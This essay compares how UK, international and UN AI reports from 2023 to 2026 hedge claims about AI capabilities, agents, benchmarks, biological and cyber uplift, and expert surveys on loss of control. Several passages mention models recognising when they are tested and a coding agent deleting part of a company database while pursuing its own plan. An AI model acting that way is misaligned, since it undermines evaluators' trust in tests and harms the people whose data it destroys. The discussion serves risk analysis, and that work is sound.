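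The firmer wording is partly justified. In 2025, AI systems solved Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and memorised answers can hardly explain that, because the competition sets new problems every year. By 2026 it was difficult to argue that the systems were only repeating their training data. But how far their reasoning extended was still an open question in February, and the Panel's members seem to have seen a gap. In section 3.1 they place systems "capable of causal reasoning" among medium-term developments, and a lack of causal reasoning was one of the sceptics' main complaints in the interim edition. The Panel's executive summary does not mention that this kind of reasoning might still be missing.

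### Agents, from loops to useful work

In its main paper, the UK government writes bluntly that the AI agents of 2023 "currently struggle to perform most tasks" and "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct". It also lists some things they could do, such as finding information online, playing the computer game Minecraft, and helping to synthesise chemicals by searching the web and writing code for laboratory robots.

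According to the 2025 edition, published by the UK government, most agents are "not yet reliable enough for widespread use" (executive summary) and "still struggle with work that requires many steps" (section 1.2). "Not yet" and "still" suggest that this will soon change. A year later, Bengio and colleagues call agents "increasingly able to do useful work" (section 1.2). They also report that a pop-up advertisement could derail a task, and conclude that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible" for now.

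The statements about correcting mistakes match quite well. The 2023 wording is that agents "cannot self-correct", while the wording in the 2026 executive summary is that AI systems "struggle with" recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. The change from "cannot" to "struggle" makes a large difference on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, an agent that can't correct them will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. One that catches and repairs half of them will finish 61% of the time, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

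The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in section 2.6 that agentic AI "can browse the web, use software tools, make decisions, execute code" and operate entire computers. It gives no success rate for any of these abilities. "Can" could describe an agent that books the right flight half the time or one that does so 999 times in 1,000, but few people would trust the first to buy their tickets. The executive summary does list complex or multi-step projects as a weakness, so a careful reader of the whole report would know to discount the claims in section 2.6.

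The Panel is also inconsistent about whether agents are already in use. Section 2.6 describes them as in use now, and reports that AI developers are said to be using AI to generate 75% of their new code. But section 3.1 lists "early agentic systems handling real-world tasks" as a short-term development, under the heading of possible future trajectories. Different members may have drafted the two passages, or the list may include trends that had already begun. Officials who relied on different sections could give their ministers different advice about whether to act now.

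### Which limitations stayed on the lists

Each text has a main list of things that AI does badly. A dash in the table means that an item is not on that list, though the text may mention it elsewhere.

| Limitation | UK main paper, 2023 | Safety Report, interim 2024 | Safety Report, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | "regularly" gives plausible but wrong answers | Cannot "reliably" avoid them | Cannot "consistently" avoid them | Cannot avoid them "with very high reliability" | Weak at "producing factual outputs" |
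| Long tasks | Less reliable over many steps, such as writing a novel | – | Cannot carry out multi-day projects alone | Cannot carry out multi-day projects alone | Weak at "complex or multi-step projects" |
| Physical work | – | Cannot do useful household tasks | Cannot do useful household work | Cannot do useful household work | Weak at "interacting with physical systems" |
| New ideas | – | Cannot develop "entirely novel complex ideas" | – | Cannot solve problems that need "novel insight" | – |
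| Languages and cultures | – | – | – | Worse in languages with little digital presence | Uneven across languages and cultures |
| Knowledge of a workplace | Lacks context about a particular company or project | – | – | – | – |

False statements are the only limitation on all five lists, but the standard has risen. A system that avoids false statements most of the time might count as reliable, but "very high reliability" requires considerably fewer errors. False statements could therefore have stayed on the list even if AI became much more accurate between 2024 and 2026. No edition gives an error rate that would count as success, so readers can't tell how much of the problem remains.

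An item's absence doesn't mean that developers had solved the problem. The inability to produce novel ideas is on the 2024 list, missing in 2025 and back in a different form in 2026. AI systems are unlikely to have gained the ability and then lost it. The writers probably just chose different examples. (Events overtook the 2026 entry within months.)

Whether a report says AI can do something depends heavily on the standard it uses. In October 2023 the UK government listed directing the activities of robots among the things frontier AI could do, "with varying degrees of success and reliability". Seven months later, Bengio listed useful robotic tasks among the things AI could not do. The first list included anything AI had managed to some degree, while the second required the work to be of use in somebody's home.

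The UN report's "multi-step" is broader than the "multi-day" of the Safety Report's 2026 edition, but it is probably loose wording for very long projects. Almost any useful task has several steps, and the UN report itself says that agents had outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours. Taken literally, "multi-step" would mean that the UN report in July rated agents as less capable than the Safety Report had in February. "Multi-day" gives a better idea of where the limit lay.

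The entry on languages is among the most useful for the UN's member states, many of which have languages that AI systems handle poorly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture (section 1.2). An unhedged sentence such as "AI can answer questions about daily life" could therefore be roughly true for the United States but false for Ethiopia.

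### Tests that overstate and tests that understate

In 2023 the UK government mainly worried that AI was more capable than tests showed. It wrote that current capabilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess" and that they had appeared faster than expected. Users and researchers frequently found abilities that pre-release testing had missed. Better instructions, tools or supporting software could also improve a model's performance without changing the model itself.

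An example in the interim edition shows how far a first test result can understate what a model can do, although Bengio uses it to illustrate rapid progress. OpenAI's GPT-4 at first seemed able to solve 42.5% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems). Later researchers, still using GPT-4, reached 84.3%, about twice the first score (section 2.3.2).

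Scores can also be too high. Models learn from vast amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen, but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 questions on a test because they were in its training data. It will score 68% (20 plus 60% of the other 80), which is eight points too high, and no one could tell from the score alone. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it (section 1.2).

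Both the interim and 2025 editions warn that tests "overestimate or underestimate" what AI can do, because test conditions differ from the real world. The warning is accurate but hard to use, because an official who knows only that a score of 70% could be wrong in either direction has no reason to raise or lower it.

Bengio and colleagues give more guidance in the 2026 edition, where they describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. In one study, an agent wrote code that worked, but people had to do a lot more to it before they could use it in a real project. In another, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. For dangerous abilities, though, Bengio and colleagues mainly worry that tests will understate what a system can do. Some models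 recognise tests, and performance depends so heavily on the exact instructions that it is difficult to prove a system is unable to do something.

The right way to adjust test results depends on the decision. A tax office choosing software should probably assume that the system will do worse on its own files than on a benchmark. A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should allow that it may be able to do more than the tests found, especially if the testers had little time. None of the reports gives this advice in quite these terms, but most of the evidence for it is in the 2026 edition.

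The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes several of these problems in section 2.1 and adds that an increasing number of benchmarks are too easy. Once systems get almost every question right, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. The section's title is nevertheless firm: AI capabilities "are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". This is in some tension with the doubts about the tests, but the claim that capabilities are advancing is well supported, because scores have risen on many different tests, including new ones that researchers designed to be difficult. How much capabilities have advanced is much less certain.

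The 2026 edition and the UN report also interpret what is evidently the same test result differently. AI agents did better than human researchers on two-hour AI research tasks but worse on eight-hour ones. In section 1.3 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive" and caution that it leaves out real-world difficulties, such as ambiguous goals and long waits to learn whether an idea worked. In section 2.6 of the UN report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that this result and one from a similar benchmark "represent a floor, not a ceiling, for performance", because AI has improved since researchers published them.

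Both points can be correct. If newer systems are better, they should score at least as well on the same tasks, so the old result is a floor for test scores, but not necessarily for how much an agent would help in a real laboratory, where the work is less tidy. The Panel's phrase doesn't distinguish test scores from usefulness in a laboratory. Someone who read only the UN report would adjust the result upwards, and someone who read only the Safety Report would adjust it downwards.

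### What the UN report's scores leave out

The strongest evidence about current abilities from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a set of benchmark scores at the start of section 2. The Panel reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Top scores also rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 on FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

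These sentences don't use "may" or "some experts", and that confidence is partly justified. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error on a score of 45% is only about two percentage points either way. But this margin covers only chance in which questions the examiners included, not memorised answers, mistakes in the answer key, or the difference between exam questions and work.

The Panel also builds an interpretation into its descriptions of the tests. It calls GPQA Diamond a "PhD-level scientific reasoning test" and says that FrontierMath "tests mathematical reasoning ability". These descriptions assume that a higher score means better reasoning, which settles by definition the debate that the UK government described in 2023. Describing GPQA Diamond as a set of difficult science questions would have left that debate open.

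Humanity's Last Exam was built to be hard for general-purpose AI, which partly explains the low starting score. The best system still got 55% of the questions wrong. The Panel gives no human score for comparison, which may be wise, since such scores can rest on little evidence. In the interim edition, Bengio notes that "human performance" on ImageNet, a well-known image test, came from a single graduate student (section 3.2.2).

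GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The 2023 score of 36% was only 11 points better than chance, which makes the rise to 95% an even greater improvement than it appears. At 95%, the test is nearly saturated. It can show that AI has become very good at this kind of question, but it will help little in measuring further improvement.

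A label on the Panel's chart limits the FrontierMath scores to "Tiers 1-3", but the text omits this. The benchmark has a harder fourth tier, so the 88% score doesn't cover all of it. The figure is also out of date. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94% by September. The share of problems that the best systems failed fell from 81% in January 2025 to 12% in the UN report and 6% by September.

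Even with these qualifications, the progress is real. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts saw an even chance of AI reaching 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030 (section 1.3). The forecast and the Panel's figure may not cover exactly the same problems, but AI had clearly improved much faster than those experts expected.

All three figures are also the best published results, so different systems may have achieved them. The Panel does not say whether those systems could use tools such as web search, or how many attempts they had at each question. GPT-4's two scores on MATH show that such details can matter as much as the choice of model. The Panel warns about memorised answers and saturated tests on the next page of the UN report, in section 2.1, but does not apply those warnings to these three scores.

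## How do the reports word AI's help with biological weapons and cyberattacks?

Uplift is the extra help AI gives a person with a harmful task, beyond what other tools already give. Researchers try to measure it because a high score on a science test does not show how much an AI system would help someone do harm. The evidence on uplift changed noticeably between 2023 and 2026, so the reports' wording on weapons and hacking is a good test of whether official hedges change with the evidence.

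### Why uplift is hard to measure

Researchers give two groups of people the same task and a search engine, give one of the groups an AI system as well, and compare the results. Without the group that has only a search engine, they couldn't separate the AI system's help from what was already on the internet.

In biology, however, rules often prohibit testing the real task because the dangers are so severe, and key evidence about malicious actors is confidential, according to the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, published by the UK government (section 2.1.4). Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as exam questions or written plans that experts grade. They also disagree about who counts as a novice in these tests. Some include any member of the public, while others mean people with a bachelor's degree in a particular field, who would presumably get much further with the same advice.

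Small experiments can miss a large effect. Suppose five out of 25 people succeed with only a search engine, and ten out of 25 succeed with both a search engine and AI. AI seems to have doubled the success rate, but chance would produce a gap that big more than one time in ten, so most scientists would report no statistically significant difference. In a footnote to section 4.1.4 of the interim 2024 edition, Bengio questions whether statistical significance is a good measure of a model's risk. He adds that it is hard to say at what point better access to information becomes dangerous.

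Even a clear result can sound alarming or reassuring depending on the wording. Suppose a project has five independent stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 1% chance at the last. If AI raised the first four chances to 90% and left the last unchanged, the novice's overall chance would rise from 0.06% to 0.66%. An assessor could accurately write that AI had made success about ten times more likely, or that the novice would still almost certainly fail.

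### Biology from 2023 to 2025

In the misuse section of its main paper, the UK government reported that experts disagreed about the magnitude of the risk to biosecurity, but it didn't describe either side. It also said, as quoted earlier, that no study had yet compared AI with web search. Without such a study, it still judged the impact of current systems to be "limited", on the grounds that significant barriers remained for new laboratory work.

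The UK government was firmer in Annex B. It wrote that dependence on physical supply chains "will almost certainly remain an impediment" to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks (paragraph 7). It also wrote that barriers such as the need for equipment and practical know-how "have been falling", and that generative AI could accelerate this (paragraph 10). These statements are compatible because an obstacle can remain while becoming easier to overcome.

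By May 2024, researchers had made the comparison that was missing in 2023, so the interim edition dropped the earlier hedge. In it, Bengio wrote that the few available studies "do not provide clear evidence" that AI helped malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet did. He added an equally specific hedge, that existing studies had not tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory tasks.

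Bengio also concluded that general-purpose AI for biological uses did not present "a clear current threat". This goes a little further than the studies, since a small study that finds no clear uplift might have missed a real effect. The word "clear" makes the conclusion defensible, but a reader could easily remember it as "no current threat". The interim edition did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, because there was too little scientific work on them.

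Eight months later, the 2025 edition, published by the UK government, reversed the emphasis. Section 2.1.4 opens with "growing evidence" that AI was "lowering some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts. The change was largely due to OpenAI's o1. Several earlier models had offered no significant improvement over plans that people made with only the internet. When OpenAI tested o1, evaluators rated its plans better than those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and found details in o1's plans that they could not find online. OpenAI raised its own rating of the biological risk from low to medium.

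The earlier tests measured whether AI helped people more than the internet did, whereas the o1 test compared the model's plans with experts' plans. A model can write a better plan than an expert and still be of little use to a novice who lacks the skill to follow it. OpenAI had not tested how useful o1 was to novices, and nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work on AI's instructions. The claim about novices therefore had weaker support, such as a finding that they drafted plans faster with AI than with the internet alone. "Lowering some barriers" is a fair description of this evidence if readers notice the word "some".

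The First Key Update of October 2025 included a study from outside the AI companies, which found that language models could troubleshoot virology experiments better than 94% of the experts tested. Troubleshooting is closer to practical skill than planning is, although advising on an experiment is still easier than doing it. In the section on biological risk, Bengio wrote that AI "could soon assist" people in developing biological weapons and that the evidence was "limited and contested". But the summary box a few pages earlier says, in the present tense and without a hedge, that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats".

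### How "could not rule out" entered the reports

The best-known hedge about AI and biology came from the AI companies. Leading developers test their models before release, and some have promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The First Key Update reports that in 2025 Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with extra protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these measures, but "neither could it rule out" that further testing would show this. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 because it could not rule out that they could help novices create biological weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that they could. Google DeepMind also took extra precautions with one model, whose test results it described as an early warning sign.

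For a developer, "could not rule out" is a reason to act before the facts are in, and its precautions shouldn't be counted as evidence that the model is dangerous. It is worrying if a company still can't exclude the danger after testing a model thoroughly, but a company that has hardly tested its model could truthfully use the same words. And if a model gets nearly everything right on the existing tests, its developer may be unable to rule out danger even if the real uplift is small.

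In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues included the phrase in the list of key developments at the front of the 2026 edition. They wrote that multiple companies had added safeguards after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is accurate but less informative than the passage in the First Key Update, because it leaves out the companies' names and the fact that they had no definitive evidence of the danger. Some readers will take it as a cautious decision by the companies and others as a finding about the models.

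The writers of the Safety Report had already used similar wording of their own, about systems that did not exist yet.

| Text | What was hard or impossible to rule out | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Future biological threats | The Safety Report's |
| 2025 edition, January 2025 | Large-scale risks in "near-future models" | The Safety Report's |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Dangerous abilities in newly released models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's |
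| 2026 edition, February 2026 | Meaningful help to novices from models released in 2025 | That of "multiple AI companies" |

The "rule out" hedge hardly changed in two years, but it applied first to the future and later to products that people were already using. The developers' version is also better supported than Annex A's "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, because it concerns particular models and tests.

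### The UN Panel on biology

The main statement on biology by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appears in its list of evidence gaps (section 4.1). The panel writes that "studies show" AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for both "developing and deploying" engineered agents, but it calls the size of the risk "poorly understood". Both statements can be true, because researchers can know that the threshold is falling without knowing how far. But a minister cannot tell from them whether a weapon that used to require a leading specialist's expertise now requires a good graduate student's or almost none.

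The first half is the firmest claim about biology in any of the reports, and the Panel cites no study for it. It is also broader than the evidence in the Safety Report, because "developing and deploying" covers every stage. The strongest results there concerned plans and advice, and according to the 2025 edition, published by the UK government, the stages of turning an agent into a weapon and delivering it "remain technically complex". The second half is too vague, because "poorly understood" covers questions that were not equally unknown. By 2026, researchers knew a fair amount about how well AI could plan and troubleshoot, and much less about whether a novice could act on its advice.

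### Cyberattacks and the balance between attack and defence

Hacking is much easier to study than biological weapons, because researchers can let an AI system attack software on an isolated computer without endangering anyone, and they can usually tell whether it got in. But a person who finds a flaw can either exploit it or repair it, so the reports have to describe both how much AI helps attackers and whether it helps them more than it helps defenders.

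In its main 2023 paper, the UK government called the uplift from current models "limited", because they often gave false or unhelpful answers, and expected it to increase. It called the effect on the balance between attack and defence "uncertain", but thought defence might lag in the short term, since finding and repairing flaws with AI might require far more capable systems. In Annex B, it described experiments in using AI to find vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can exploit) as "significantly less mature" than AI's use in phishing, and forecast that full automation of hacking was unlikely by 2025. It said that generative AI would improve digital defences too, but did not say which side would gain more.

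The interim edition is slightly more reassuring. It found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate the sophisticated tasks that might give attackers the advantage (Bengio, section 4.1.3). At the time, AI systems could break into a highly insecure website but apparently could not carry out attacks that needed several steps and longer planning.

By January 2025 there was considerably more evidence. In a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, had detected 21%. A Google system found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. But without guidance, models could not solve any security puzzle that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. The 2025 edition, which the UK government published, therefore describes the risks as "growing but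 currently limited" (section 2.1.3). The word "limited" was also used in 2023, but adding "growing" and "currently" implies that it may not stay accurate for long.

The same section says that AI's impact on the balance between attackers and defenders "remains unclear", but that AI would be likely to favour attackers only if it automated tasks needed for attack but not the matching defences, or if attackers had the best AI and some defenders did not. Hospitals and small firms, for example, may be unable to afford AI-based protection, and operators of critical infrastructure adopt new tools slowly. These conditions are more useful to a government than the word "unclear", because officials can check whether their hospitals have the tools.

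In October 2025, Bengio still described the future balance between attack and defence as "currently unclear", and gave an argument for each side. Defenders have to find and repair every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But most attacks take several steps, and defenders could detect the attacker at any of them. In a DARPA test, one AI system identified 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61%. Repair lagged behind discovery, but by much less than the UK government had feared in 2023.

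The First Key Update also reported that attackers were using AI in practice, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition's list of key developments that more evidence of this had emerged. They attribute the new evidence to security analyses by AI companies. That attribution usefully limits the claim, because a company can see how people use its own service but not how they use a model they have downloaded, so there could be more misuse than the companies report. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that criminals "have been documented" using AI in cyberattacks, but does not say who documented this.

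### The Mythos findings

The most specific evidence on hacking in any of the reports is in a box in section 3.4 of the UN report. It concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave in April 2026 to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that within weeks, advanced models "autonomously discovered many previously unknown software vulnerabilities" in major operating systems and web browsers. It gives five results:

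- A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine.
- It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program for processing video, in code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Starting from publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, a model produced reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine.
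- Security fixes in the browser Firefox rose from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.
- On CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known flaw, the success rate reached 83.1%, up from 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier.

The list contains no "may" or "could", and its results are concrete enough for another expert to check. But only the Firefox figures have their own reference, a blog post by Mozilla, which makes the browser. For the programme as a whole, the Panel cites Anthropic's announcement. A reader might have expected a hedge such as "according to Anthropic" here, because the Panel complains in section 2.1 that safety testing depends too much on developers' goodwill.

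The Panel also misstates the Firefox result, calling it a "1,000% surge" in the rate of vulnerability discovery. A 1,000% rise from a baseline of 20 to 30 fixes would give 220 to 330, whereas 423 is a rise of roughly 1,300% to 2,000%, so the Panel understates the change. More importantly, the figures count fixes, not discoveries. Mozilla's engineers may have found some of the flaws in earlier months. Once users update their browsers, attackers can no longer exploit the fixed flaws, so the number is evidence of stronger defence at least as much as of greater danger.

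The discovery of a 27-year-old flaw doesn't show how many such flaws an older model or a team of people would have found with the same time and money. The UK government raised the same problem about biology in 2023. The CyberGym result does include a comparison with earlier systems, but it measures how well AI reproduces known flaws, not how well it finds new ones.

The Panel also reports that developers had restricted these "specialized defensive models" to a select group of organisations. Researchers outside that group could confirm that a flaw existed but could not run the models to test how reliably they found such flaws.

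### Did the hedges follow the evidence?

The hedges that named a missing piece of evidence kept up best with the evidence. "Studies do not yet control for this" was dropped once studies did control for it. The stated reason for calling AI's help to hackers "limited" was that the models gave too many bad answers. That description became hard to defend once models were finding flaws that people had missed for decades, and the UN Panel does not use it. The interim edition's phrase "no clear current threat", about biological weapons, also disappeared after the o1 results, though these came from a different kind of test and did not show that novices could do more.

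Some uncertainty about biological weapons was still justified, because the studies in the reports did not test whether AI could take a novice through the whole process. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, for legal and ethical reasons. Better scores on biology questions can make the danger more plausible, but they cannot replace that test. The UN Panel therefore dropped a hedge too early when it wrote "studies show" about deployment as well as development.

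The reports' wording on the balance between attack and defence stayed the same even though the evidence changed. They called it "uncertain" in October 2023, "unclear" in January 2025 and "currently unclear" that October. This is partly reasonable, because evidence that AI is getting better at hacking does not show which side will benefit more. But governments could not tell from the word "unclear" that the uncertainty had become much narrower by 2025. In 2023 it was still an open question whether AI could find serious flaws at all, and two years later the main question was whether defenders could repair them quickly enough.

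The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made some progress by writing in section 2.6 that countering malicious use "will depend in part on AI adoption for cyberdefence". This is close to the conditions in the 2025 edition, published by the UK government. Mozilla made 423 fixes in a month, but many organisations cannot repair their systems that fast because they have to test every change first. The 2025 edition gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that left systems exposed for weeks after a repair was available because administrators were slow to install it.

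## Who are the "some experts", and does the wording match what surveys find?

Many of the opinions quoted so far belong to unnamed "experts". Readers have to guess how many people hold each view, and in most cases the writers don't seem to have counted.

### What "some" and "many" leave out

"Most" means more than half, but "some" could describe 3 experts in 1,000 or 900, and "many" has no agreed minimum. If 70 out of 100 specialists thought loss of control very unlikely and 30 were worried about it, a drafter could accurately write that many experts think it unlikely and many are concerned, as the UK government did in 2023. The same wording would be just as accurate if 30 thought it very unlikely and 70 were worried.

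These words also don't show what the experts work on, how sure they are, or whether they benefit if people believe them. An economist and an engineer who trains language models can both be AI experts, but few people would give equal weight to their opinions on whether a shutdown switch will work.

The footnotes often don't fill these gaps. In Annex A, the UK government gives no source for its statement that many experts see an existential threat as having "very low likelihood" (paragraph 87). The next sentence, about people who fear a distraction from more immediate risks, has a footnote, but the reference list's numbering is off by one at that point, so the footnote leads to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The intended source is evidently the entry above it, an article that calls for a focus on the harm AI already does. The only source for "widespread divergence of opinion amongst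 AI researchers" over AGI (paragraph 29) is the magazine article by Gary Marcus that the main paper also cites.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI reached gold-medal standard in the Mathematical Olympiad "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted" (section 2). It cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, so readers have to look there to find out who these experts were. Section 2.6 gives no reference for the "some forecasters" who expect AI to speed up its own development.

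### The experts behind Annex A

Annex A reveals an unusual amount about its experts. The UK government warns that many of those who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, and lists the names and employers of 50 people who contributed to the paper. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Another seven worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, IBM or Stability AI. Most of the rest came from universities and public bodies.

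The list makes some of the vague wording easier to interpret. According to paragraph 33, "several" experts at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The list includes nine people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so if the paragraph refers to those laboratories, "several" probably meant at least a third of the nine. Three of the nine worked in policy or public affairs rather than research.

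But the list doesn't show who held which view on existential risk, or whether "many" meant 10 people or 40. The drafters could have asked each expert for a probability and published the answers without names. Those answers would have been more informative than "many", even if the sample was unrepresentative.

### A survey from 2023

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They released the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, too late for the UK papers. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

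Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. An official drafter could have counted them among either the optimistic experts or the worried ones.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the questions. Another group of respondents gave a median 10% chance that people's inability to control AI would lead to extinction or disempowerment, twice the median for AI causing the same outcome in any way. The two medians are inconsistent, because a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Similarly, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the full automation of all occupations the same chance until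 2116. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys may therefore mean little.

### The Delphi study of 2025

A more recent study allows a better comparison with the 2026 reports. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees its members' anonymous answers between rounds. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, policymakers, and risk specialists from large companies.

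The experts assessed 24 risks, but each rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no additional measures, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Without additional measures, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

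More than a million deaths would count as "catastrophic", but so would financial losses above $100 billion or a global loss of privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". An expert who expected an extremely expensive cyberattack and no deaths could have given the same answer as one who expected mass deaths.

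Of the 24 risks, the closest to loss of control is probably AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, though none matches exactly. The dangerous capabilities category also overlaps with loss of control because it includes deception and the ability of AI systems to spread themselves, but it covers misuse by people as well.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
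| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same | None | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals | 2030 | Mean about 17%, or 9% with additional measures |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with additional measures |

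Such figures can vary greatly with the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap, but someone could reasonably give a catastrophe a 20% chance in the Delphi study and still call human extinction "highly unlikely", as many experts do in Annex A.

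### How far apart were the experts?

For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues report an average of 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how far the average might move with a different panel of the same kind, not the range of the experts' individual answers, which must have varied much more.

A rough calculation gives a standard deviation of about 26 points for individual answers. The 95% interval is 9.5 points wide, which is nearly four standard errors, so the standard error of the average is about 2.4 points. About 120 members of the panel claimed expertise in this risk, and 2.4 times the square root of 120 is about 26. If only 80 of them answered the question, the standard deviation would be about 22.

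A probability can't be below zero, so a spread this wide around an average of 21.5% suggests many low answers and a few very high ones. For example, if 60 of 100 experts said 5%, 25 said 25% and 15 said 80%, the average would be about 21% and the standard deviation 26 points. Most of these imaginary experts would think a catastrophe improbable, even though the average is above one in five. The real answers may have been distributed differently, but Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts "diverge sharply" over the probability of catastrophe. They found more disagreement about dangerous capabilities and misaligned AI than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

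### Are the official summaries fair?

The UK government fairly described opinion in 2023 when it said there were "many experts" on both sides. About half of the researchers who answered the question about control that autumn gave less than a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and about half gave 10% or more. "Very low" is harder to defend as a description of the typical sceptical view. The median answer to the broader question was one in 20, which an engineer would consider very high for a bridge collapse. Some respondents gave much lower figures, and the government may have had people like them in mind.

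The 2026 edition's statement that some experts consider loss of control "implausible" is harder to check, because neither survey asked about plausibility. The comments that Saeri and colleagues collected suggest that the word covers at least two opinions. One member of the panel argued that any harm would come from human values imprinted on a model, because AI has no goals of its own. Another replied that a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a plan it has made is already pursuing a goal in conflict with a person's. The two might agree about everything the agent did and disagree only about what to call it. A statement that "some experts" find the risk implausible would group people who reject the concept with people who accept it but think the chance is tiny.

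The 2025 edition's three groups of experts fit the surveys' wide range of answers better than the 2026 edition's two, because the three groups separate people who think loss of control is likely from those who give it only a modest chance. The 2026 edition could not have used the Delphi study, which came out four months later, but the earlier survey already showed a wide spread.

### Who answered, and who didn't

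The people who answered these surveys were probably more worried than other experts. About 85% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not take part. Of the 272 people on Saeri and colleagues' panel, 163 were recruited through 826 invitations, which the team sent using its own database and colleagues' recommendations. The rest came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. All but three of the panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and a person who finds the risks implausible is unlikely to choose that career. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

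This could change the result considerably. If the fifth of experts who responded gave an average of 17% for AI pursuing its own goals, and the other four-fifths would have given 5%, the average across all of them would be 7.4%. Nobody knows what the others would have answered, so the calculation shows only that an ordinary bias could push the average above the 10% line. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

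The official reports also have a selection problem, but it is harder to see. Civil servants tend to consult people who are prominent, willing and easy to reach, and only Annex A describes its group in any detail. The survey and report groups also overlap. Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN Panel, co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of the people who wrote it also served as its experts. So the surveys and reports may agree partly because some of the same people contributed to both. If they disagree, the report isn't necessarily wrong, because its "experts" may be a different group from those surveyed.

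### The disputes the UN report does name

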